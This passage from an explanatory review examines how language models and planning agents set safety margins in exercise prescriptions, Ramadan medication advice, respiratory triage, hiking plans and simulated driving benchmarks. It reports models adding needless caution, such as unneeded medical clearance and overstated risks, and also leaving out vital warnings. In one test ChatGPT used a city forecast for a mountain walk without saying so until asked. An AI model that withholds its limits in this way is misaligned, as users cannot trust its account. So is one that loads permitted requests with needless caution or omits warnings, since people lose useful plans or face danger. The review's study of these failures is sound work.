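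A later model made the opposite mistake and was not cautious enough. *ChatGPT-4o-Generated Exercise Plans for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Akrimi, Schwensfeier and colleagues, 2025) examines nine plans generated in September 2024 for three imaginary patients. The most common safety problem was that the plans did not mention a medical check-up, even for patients who needed one. ChatGPT-4o also recommended high-intensity training to a man with proliferative retinopathy, a diabetic eye disease in which hard exercise can cause bleeding or detach the retina. All nine plans did increase the training load over time.

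These studies used different patients and requests, so they don't show that models became less cautious between 2023 and 2024. But in both, the level of caution did not match the person's risk. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The AI recommendation paradox*, reviewed 24 studies published up to June 2025 and found both too much and too little caution. They identified safety flaws in 14 studies, including unsafe starting loads for an obese beginner and a running plan that coaches thought progressed too quickly. The review is not fully reliable on details, since it attributes an example about heavy deadlifts for people with a slipped disc to Dergaa and colleagues, none of whose five patients had one.

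He and colleagues also describe three trials comparing ChatGPT programmes with ones made by human experts. The experts' programmes produced better results in all three, on measures such as strength, endurance and jumping. Too much caution in the ChatGPT programmes could explain this, but in at least one trial a personal trainer also supervised the group following the expert's programme and adjusted its sessions.

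Research published in 2026 still reports problems with progression. *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?*, a systematic review, lists progression among the recurring weaknesses of AI advice on rehabilitation. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Professional Expertise in Adapted Physical Activity* compares programmes written by experts and by AI, and finds large gaps between the two in safety and progression for osteoarthritis. The gaps were smallest for people at high risk of falls, possibly because fall-prevention programmes are highly standardised and easier for a model to reproduce.

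DeepSeek-V3 got the best safety ratings. *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation* (Perrero, Gardalini and colleagues, 2026) tested it in March 2026. Two specialists rated its programmes for four imaginary heart patients 5 out of 5 for safety, and a fifth programme got 4.8. Some of the precautions were specific. For example, the programme for a woman with heart failure included daily weighing, since sudden weight gain can be a sign of fluid building up. But the researchers told the model to "prioritize safety above all else" and to specify gradual progression, so the ratings don't show how cautious it would have been without those instructions.

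### Fasting and breathing problems

Many Muslims with diabetes fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan and have to adjust their medication. A safe plan also needs a condition for breaking the fast, such as blood sugar falling below a set limit. For *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients* (2026), Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in March 2026 on 23 cases in English and Arabic, twice, two weeks apart. Of the 276 responses, 77% fully followed the international guideline, 12% followed it partly, and 11% contradicted it or were unsafe. Contradictory or unsafe responses made up 14% of those in Arabic and 8% of those in English, but the overall effect of language on accuracy was not statistically significant.

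The study counts advice on when to break the fast as one part of a completeness score, which also covers doses, timing, blood sugar checks, fluid intake and an assessment before Ramadan. It does not report how many responses included that advice. About 76% of responses got the top score, but the researchers note that some left out when to break the fast. A response that covered the point might still have said only "stop if you feel unwell", which is much less useful than a specific blood sugar level to someone with a glucose meter.

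Patients who asked again could also get different advice. The accuracy rating for the same question changed between the two days in about a third of cases, though inconsistent scoring may explain some of the changes.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured specific caution more directly. In July 2026 the researchers put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots. Two respiratory physicians, who did not know which model had written each response, checked it against a list drawn up in advance for that question. One measure was whether the response identified every essential warning sign in an emergency. Another was whether it gave complete *safety-netting*, which is close to a contingency plan and specifies which changes should make the patient seek help, how urgently,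 and what they should not try to manage alone.

| Measure | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warning signs, 50 emergencies | 88% | 78% | 68% |
| Complete safety-netting, 100 questions that needed it | 88% | 79% | 70% |
| Recommended care not urgent enough, all 150 questions | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Recommended care too urgent, all 150 questions | 5% | 7% | 7% |

All three models usually told patients when to change the plan, but even the best one gave incomplete advice in about one case in eight. Gemini and Grok understated the urgency more often than they overstated it, so the models were not consistently too cautious. A third of the questions were about emergencies, far more than in ordinary use, so the percentages do not show how often patients get bad advice in practice.

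The urgency figures also leave at least two of ChatGPT-5.5's responses to emergencies unexplained. Its advice was right or acceptable in 42 of the 50 emergencies and not urgent enough in four. Advice can't be too urgent for an emergency, and only two of the model's 150 responses gave no recommendation, so those categories can't account for all of the remaining four. The warning-sign and safety-netting results come from separate ratings, so this doesn't affect them directly.

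### Hands-on tests of outdoor plans

No study seems to have had experts systematically rate hiking plans written by language models. The closest is *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education*, which rates answers to 80 questions about health at high altitude but does not rate trip plans. The other evidence comes from writers and guides who tried chatbots on routes they knew.

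In *Can AI help to plan tramping trips?* (Wilderness, 2025), Chris Williams asked ChatGPT to plan two day walks in Canterbury, New Zealand. When he asked which day would have the best weather for a walk to a mountain hut, it gave him the forecast for the city of Christchurch. It did not mention that it had no access to detailed mountain forecasts until he asked why it had used the city's. An experienced walker would probably notice the mistake, but a beginner might see a sunny forecast and leave the waterproofs at home.

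ChatGPT did better on supplies. Williams approved of its advice on food, water and first aid, though in winter he would have taken both a fleece and an insulated jacket, while ChatGPT suggested one or the other. It also warned of specific hazards, including wasps in summer and fords that might need a four-wheel-drive vehicle after rain. But it left out an easier track to the hut, which a tired party could have used as a fallback. Williams does not say whether it suggested a turnaround time.

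In a test described in ExplorersWeb's *When ChatGPT Plans Your Trek*, ChatGPT's estimate of supplies was accurate but included no spare gas. It estimated that a hiker on Greenland's Arctic Circle Trail would need 6 to 8 kg of food and one 230-gram gas canister. The writer had carried 7 kg of food and the same size of canister on an extended version of the trail, plus a smaller spare canister. Claude's gear list for the Grand Canyon erred towards carrying too much, according to *Should You Let AI Plan Your Next Backpacking Trip?*, on Andrew Skurka's blog. The list included hiking boots, separate shoes for river crossings and a splint. The reviewer thought lighter footwear would do for both walking and crossing rivers, and that a hiker could improvise a splint.

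Landymore reports in *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger* that Stephen Hui, who wrote the guidebook *105 Hikes*, found that ChatGPT gave decent directions for popular trails in British Columbia but struggled with obscure trails and current conditions. Hui pointed out that hikers can normally reach the mountain tops there only from July to October, and that people who ask about them in winter may not expect snow. Brent Calkin, whose team rescued the two hikers on Unnecessary Mountain, also tried ChatGPT and found that its answers depended heavily on the question. This is a problem for beginners, who may not know to ask about snow.

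An older test found both useful and excessive caution in the same plan. In a 2024 study described by the University of Plymouth, three marine biologists used ChatGPT to plan a beach clean-up for students. The plan included a specific, usable warning that people could slip on seaweed-covered rocks at low tide. It also exaggerated the risk of strain from carrying bags of litter, which the researchers considered low.

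These tests cover a handful of trips, and the writers chose which questions to ask and which faults to report. So the tests, like the rescue cases, don't show how common the faults are.

### What a safety score measures

Suppose someone planning a winter walk gets two answers from different chatbots. The first is "Check the conditions and consult a local guide." The second is "Turn back if you reach hard snow, or if you are not at the hut by 13:00." A rater who only asks whether the advice could cause harm might give both full marks, because neither recommends anything dangerous. An expert rater, such as a guide, may also fill in the missing details without noticing, because they already know which conditions matter. The walker may not know, and only the second answer specifies when to turn back.

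A safety rating also leaves out the drawbacks of too much caution. A plan can include a month of exercise that is too easy, or an appointment that nobody needed, and still be rated safe.

The Ramadan study's safety scale gave credit for warnings and advice to consult a clinician, as well as for avoiding harmful instructions. About 91% of responses got the top safety rating, but 11% contradicted the guideline or were unsafe, so at least four responses were in both groups. They may have contradicted the guideline in harmless ways, or their warnings may have offset bad advice in the rating. Xiao and colleagues prevented such offsetting in their own study by deciding beforehand that disclaimers and advice to see a clinician could not make up for unsafe content.

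Researchers disagree about whether the same advice is a fault. Zaleski and colleagues counted unnecessary medical clearance as an error, whereas He and colleagues counted a plan as unsafe if it left out necessary screening before exercise. Both rules are reasonable, but a model that always added "see your doctor first" would do badly under the first and well under the second.

The table compares how the studies treated excess caution and how closely their raters agreed. An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The studies used different statistics, so small differences between their scores mean little.

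| Study | Models and test date | Agreement between raters | Treatment of excess caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaleski and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5, March 2023 | 1.0 | Needless medical clearance was an error |
| Dergaa and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | No scores | Described in comments |
| Akrimi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, September 2024 | 0.76 | Not part of the safety rating |
| Perrero and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, March 2026 | No figure | Not part of the safety rating |
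| Alomair and colleagues | GPT-5.3, Gemini Flash 3.1 and Copilot, March 2026 | No figure | Not part of the safety rating |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, July 2026 | 0.82 to 0.91 on the main ratings | Counted separately as too much urgency |

Raters agreed least in *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025 the researchers had Gemini 2.5 write 45 exercise programmes for three imaginary patients with complex health risks. Three experts rated the programmes, and their agreement was only 0.14 overall and 0.20 on safety. For one set of knee programmes, two experts gave average scores above 4 out of 5 and the third gave 2.96. The third expert scored one set of diabetes programmes higher than the other two did, so strictness alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

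The experts' comments suggest that they disagreed because some put strict safety first, while others cared more about whether the programme was practical and made the patient fitter. An average rating hides this disagreement about how much risk is worth taking. The programmes may also have been similar in quality, which lowers this agreement statistic even when raters differ only slightly.

High agreement does not prove the ratings are right either. Zaleski and colleagues acknowledge that their two raters had shared mentors and training, which could have given them the same biases. The physicians in the respiratory study had a detailed checklist for each question and had practised on 70 other responses, so their agreement shows mainly that they applied the checklist consistently.

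Mountain guides could use the same method for hiking plans. Before seeing any model's answer, they could list the turnaround time, water and warning signs that a plan for each route should include, and decide how much margin would be excessive. They could then count plans with too little margin separately from plans with too much.

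## Experiments that try to make models leave better margins

A low score can show that a plan lacks a margin, but rarely why. Experiments that change one part of the task are better at finding the cause. If a model leaves a larger margin when given better information, it probably lacked that information before, whereas if a reminder alone is enough, the model already had the information and wasn't using it.

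### Three changes to the driving test

The most common failure in *DynaDrive-Bench*'s simulated city was bringing the car home with too little energy for the next morning. To find out why, the researchers changed the task in three ways and reran 60 of the days with Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

Giving the agents exact live information about the whole city made little difference to Luna and MiMo. Luna's average number of energy failures fell from 17.7 to 16 and MiMo's from 5 to 4, while Sonnet's fell from 6.3 to 3.

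A one-sentence reminder about the reserve cut these failures by 40% to 68%. The agents' instructions already included the requirement, and in the main test Sonnet had failed even on days when it mentioned the next day's drive. The researchers think requirements lose influence over a long task. The reminder may also have worked by signaling that the reserve mattered more than the many other rules in the instructions, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

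The third change removed the clause in the instructions that allowed a shortfall of 10% of the recommended minimum. The researchers still applied this tolerance when they scored the days. Sonnet's failures fell from 6.3 to 2, while the other two agents' results hardly changed. This fits Sonnet's habit of planning to use up the tolerance. In one run, a Claude model wrote "I should have refueled" after calculating that it was 0.63 litres short when the limit was 0.6.

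Without the clause, an agent that aims exactly at the stated requirement has a hidden margin of 0.6 litres or 0.6 kWh, because the stated requirement exceeds the real one by that amount.

When Sonnet aims for the limit, it fails whenever the car uses slightly more energy than expected. Better information makes its estimate more accurate, and a stricter limit leaves room for error. The difference between three failures and two in 60 days is too small to show which change helps more.

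### Simulating plans before acting

The researchers then built SimAct, short for "simulate before acting", which lets an agent try out its plans. It works as follows:

1. The agent writes up to four complete plans for the rest of the day. Its instructions tell it to include at least two clearly different starting times.
2. The simulator copies the current situation into a forecast version of the city. This copy contains typical traffic, forecasts for car parks and chargers, and any crash the agent already knows about.
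3. The simulator plays each plan to the end of the day in the copy, which takes no time in the city itself.
4. For each plan, the agent sees the lateness, the waiting at the door, the spending and the energy left beyond the next day's need. The tool recommends the cheapest plan that finishes the day.
5. The agent follows that plan or chooses another, one action at a time. If something unexpected happens, it has to simulate again.

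All eight agents improved on the full set of 144 days, and their mean score rose from 34.6 to 48.2. Claude Opus 5.5 gained the most, from 38.3 to 62.5, and overtook GPT-6 Sol, which reached 59.7. Total energy failures fell from 94 to 17, and Luna had 12 of those 17. Opus's users waited less than 5 minutes at the door on an average finished day, down from 26.

The agents that had been very punctual also became less so. GPT-6 Sol was on time for 75% of its appointments, down from 93%, and it left four days unfinished instead of one, though energy was not the reason for any of the four. The two agents that had been late most often, MiMo and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, became more punctual. All eight agents were now on time for between 71% and 82% of their appointments. This brought the four that had been most punctual closer to the roughly 62% that the benchmark's penalties for waiting and lateness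 imply. A user who minds lateness more than those penalties assume might have preferred the earlier departures.

Part of the gain came from information the agents did not have in the main test, because SimAct's recommendation uses the same cost formula as the final score. When the researchers had the tool rank plans without the formula's weights, the three agents they tried kept just over half of their gain on average, but DeepSeek kept almost none. SimAct's instructions also describe early arrival as a cost and tell the agent to keep a margin only where a requirement could otherwise fail, so some of the reduction in waiting may come from the wording.

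The simulator itself still mattered. When the agents had to predict the outcome of each plan themselves, Luna scored 34.0, compared with 27.5 in the main test and 44.3 with SimAct. DeepSeek's score fell from 29.6 to 24.1 even though it finished 134 days instead of 125, so the days it finished must have turned out worse for the user. A model that only imagines how its plans will turn out may finish more of them but with worse results for the user.

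With SimAct, the agents had to read 1.7 to 3.3 times as much text per day, and Opus wrote about twelve times as much. The method also needs a working simulation of the place, which isn't available for most hikes.

### Why one forecast cannot size a buffer

SimAct runs each plan through a single version of the day. This can show that the plan would leave the user out of fuel or waiting for an hour, but not how much the day could vary.

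The journey from the first section lasts 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The traveller finds being a minute late nine times as bad as being a minute early. In a single forecast, the journey takes exactly 60 minutes. The table shows how bad two plans are for the traveller, in equivalent minutes of waiting.

| Time allowed | Cost in the single forecast | Average cost with real delays |
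|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0 | 40 |
| 73 minutes | 13 | 18 |

The plan without a buffer looks better in the forecast, although it costs more than twice as much on average. The result would be the same whether the standard deviation were 2 minutes or 30. To choose the buffer's size, the simulator would have to run each plan through many versions of the day with different delays and compare the averages.

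GPT-6 Sol's results show this weakness. When the researchers forced it to follow the recommended plan, it scored 40.6, well below the 50.7 it scored without a simulator. They explain that its own choice of departure time was better than the forecast's. Some weaker agents did about as well or slightly better when they had to follow the plan.

*PlanU*, like several earlier methods, explores a tree of possible actions and what might follow from each. The earlier methods keep one number for each action, such as its average result, but PlanU stores a spread of results from poor to good and updates it after every trial.

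A simple investment choice shows what can go wrong without this. Stock A always earns 0.9. Stock B earns 1 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.6. One of the earlier methods assumes that the most frequent outcome will happen, so it values B at 1 and buys it. A travel planner makes the same mistake if it assumes the train will be on time because it usually is. Two of the methods did poorly even when the researchers told them to consider uncertainty.

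PlanU's travel test used 45 TravelPlanner tasks with added delays. About 19% of flights and 2% of trains ran late, and a delay could ruin later parts of the trip. PlanU's plans covered 37.8% of the necessary transport, food and accommodation (the task completion rate), compared with 23.4% for the next-best method. They satisfied 22.2% of the constraints, compared with 8.9%.

These figures don't show how much spare time the plans contained. PlanU also explores unfamiliar options more actively than the other methods, so its lead may not come only from its handling of delays. By default it chooses actions by their average result, so it will leave a buffer only if the score penalizes lateness. It also learns by trying actions repeatedly, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real flight.

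### Formulas and safety rules in the prompt

Liu and colleagues put the formula for the best order into the prompt for the newspaper seller's problem. Their clearest results come from a version in which demand ranged from 901 to 1,200 instead of 1 to 300. In both versions, the best order for the cheap product is 150 units higher than for the expensive one.

| Model | Difference between the two orders, without the formula | Difference with the formula |
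|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 150 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 132 |
| LLaMA-8B | −11 | 1 |
| Best orders | 150 | 150 |

With the formula, GPT-4o's orders depended on the costs exactly as they should. GPT-4 came close but still sometimes adjusted the right answer to reduce risk, even though every possible order in this version made a profit. LLaMA-8B made mistakes in the calculation. The researchers raised the demand and added the formula at the same time, so the higher demand may explain part of the improvement.

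The two GPT models could therefore do the arithmetic but did not reliably do it unprompted. The formula also needs a known distribution, and Liu and colleagues left skewed demand out of these results because the prompt gave no usable formula for it. GPT-4 identified this gap and gave a hypothetical answer, while LLaMA-8B wrongly assumed a bell curve. The same problem would arise in planning a hike, since walking times are skewed too.

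Safety rules in the prompt are meant to help with an earlier step, which is noticing that something could go wrong. Wen and colleagues gave models written policies for the kind of hazard in each picture. With the policies, GPT-5.1 missed 7.7% of the hazards, down from 34.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro missed 9.2%, down from 29.7%. The miss rate of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, fell from 53.6% to 2.9%, but another small model still missed 64.4%. The answers also became slightly more helpful on average.

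Asking the models to describe the picture first did not reliably help, and Gemini 3 Pro's misses rose to 36.3%. Failing to see what was in the picture was therefore probably not the models' main problem. However, each policy matched the hazard's category, so it was also a hint about what to look for. Every case contained a hazard, so the test could not show whether the policies would cause needless warnings about harmless pictures.

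Wen and colleagues also trained two small models to respond without the policy as they would with it. This reduced the share of hazards that one model missed from 67.5% to 5.7%. Training the same model on two existing collections of safety preferences had increased the share it missed, to 69.0% and 78.7%.

One of their examples shows that a model can notice a hazard without leaving the right margin. A user camping in a canyon as a storm approaches asks for calming rain sounds. The original model suggests some and doesn't mention flooding. The trained model warns the user first and recommends higher ground, but it also suggests moving the tent 3 to 6 metres from the water's edge, or to "a sheltered ravine if one is available". A few metres may be far too little in a flash flood, and a ravine is where the water would run. Both language models that scored the answer gave it full marks for safety.

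### Planning only as far as the facts reach

An agent can also reduce its risk by deciding less in advance. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches to planning in text games where the model had to find a coin in a building or move an object around a house. A conservative agent relied only on what it had been told or had seen, so it might plan as far as the next unexplored room. An aggressive agent guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and made a new plan when an action failed.

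Both approaches solved a similar share of the tasks. The conservative agents usually had far fewer failed attempts, but in the household tasks they failed more often when the models wrote a formal description for a conventional planning program to solve. The aggressive agents saved few calls to the model when they had nothing to base their guesses on. When the researchers gave them accurate statistics about the building, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents.

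The statistics were statements such as "83% of the time, room_3 is to the west of room_8". Huang and colleagues found that the models treated them almost as facts, especially the higher percentages. A travel planner that treats a train as almost certain to be on time because it is on time 83% of the time will leave no buffer for the other 17%. The statistics came from the test problems themselves, so the researchers didn't measure what happens when they are wrong.

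One agent used a mixed strategy, starting aggressively and becoming conservative after a set number of failures. This rule is a trigger in the sense used here. With models that wrote their plans directly, the mixed agent failed less often than the aggressive agent and needed almost as few calls.

A failed move in these games only means trying again, whereas an agent that books a non-refundable hotel before checking the ferry can lose the user's money. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning when mistakes are expensive or irreversible. But if the agent waits until the ferry is confirmed, the hotel may be full. And a walker without a phone signal can't ask for the next step, so the nearest equivalent is a written plan with decision points like Munter's.

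### How the remedies compare

The table matches each remedy to the criteria for a sound plan that it is most likely to improve.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it costs | Criteria it could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of a reserve | Knowing which reserve matters | One sentence | Reserves |
| Stricter stated limit | Knowing the real limit | A little more fuel or time | Reserves, possibly buffers |
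| SimAct | A simulator and a forecast | 1.7 to 3.3 times the input text, and less punctuality for some agents | Reserves, and less excess buffer |
| PlanU | A simulator with realistic delays | Many trial runs | Buffers and fallback options, though the travel test measured neither |
| Formula in the prompt | The cost of each error and the spread of outcomes | A short calculation | Buffer fitted to uncertainty and stakes |
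| Safety rules in the prompt | A rule for the right kind of hazard | A longer prompt, and perhaps needless warnings | Check of conditions, and other criteria that depend on noticing a hazard |
| Conservative planning | An agent that can observe as it goes | More calls to the model | Check of conditions, and fallback options that stay open |

The reminder is the easiest of these methods to apply, and direct evidence from a planning task supports it, but it works only for a margin that someone has already thought of. SimAct can expose a shortage or a long wait that nobody asked about, but only if the simulator represents it. None of the experiments tested whether a model sets a turnaround time, adjusts a plan to the party's ability or tells the user to leave a return time with someone.

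### What to ask for in a prompt

Most people can't build a simulator, but they can change what they ask. The table gives some possible requests and the evidence for each.

| Request | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "I need at least half a litre of water left at the end. Show how much the plan leaves." | **Partly tested.** A reminder of a stated reserve worked in simulated driving. Nobody tested it with water. |
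| "I have to be at the pier by 11:40," when 11:50 would do | **Partly tested.** Hiding a tolerance helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 but not the other two agents. |
| "Compare three departure times, with the wait and the risk of being late for each." | **Partly tested.** Comparing plans helped with a simulator. Without one, it helped one model and harmed another. |
| "The journey takes 60 minutes, give or take 10, and a minute late is nine times as bad as a minute early. Use this formula to work out the buffer." | **Partly tested.** The formula worked for two older models on stock orders, but nobody tried it on journeys. |
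| "Check this route for flooding, and put any warning first." | **Partly tested.** Rules for the right kind of hazard helped with pictures. The position of the warning is untested. |
| "Consider uncertainty." | **Tested, without success,** on one simple investment choice. |
| "Give me a turnaround time and a way back that will still be open then." | **Untested** in these experiments. |
| "Before you plan, ask how fast I walk and whether there is a later bus." | **Untested** in these experiments. |

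It is worth asking models to put the warning first because people can miss a warning at the end of a long answer. When Wen and colleagues had experts check 100 of GPT-5.1's answers, the experts gave 49 of them no credit for identifying the risk, while the automatic scoring gave no credit to 42. The experts were stricter about warnings that came after pages of helpful advice.

A beginner may not know which reserve or hazard to name in the specific requests. Describing the whole trip can help. A climber who asks for enough food and water "from leaving the tent until we are back at the car" includes the descent without having to think of it as a separate risk. The climber can also ask how much weight, time or money each precaution adds, and leave out the ones that aren't worth it.
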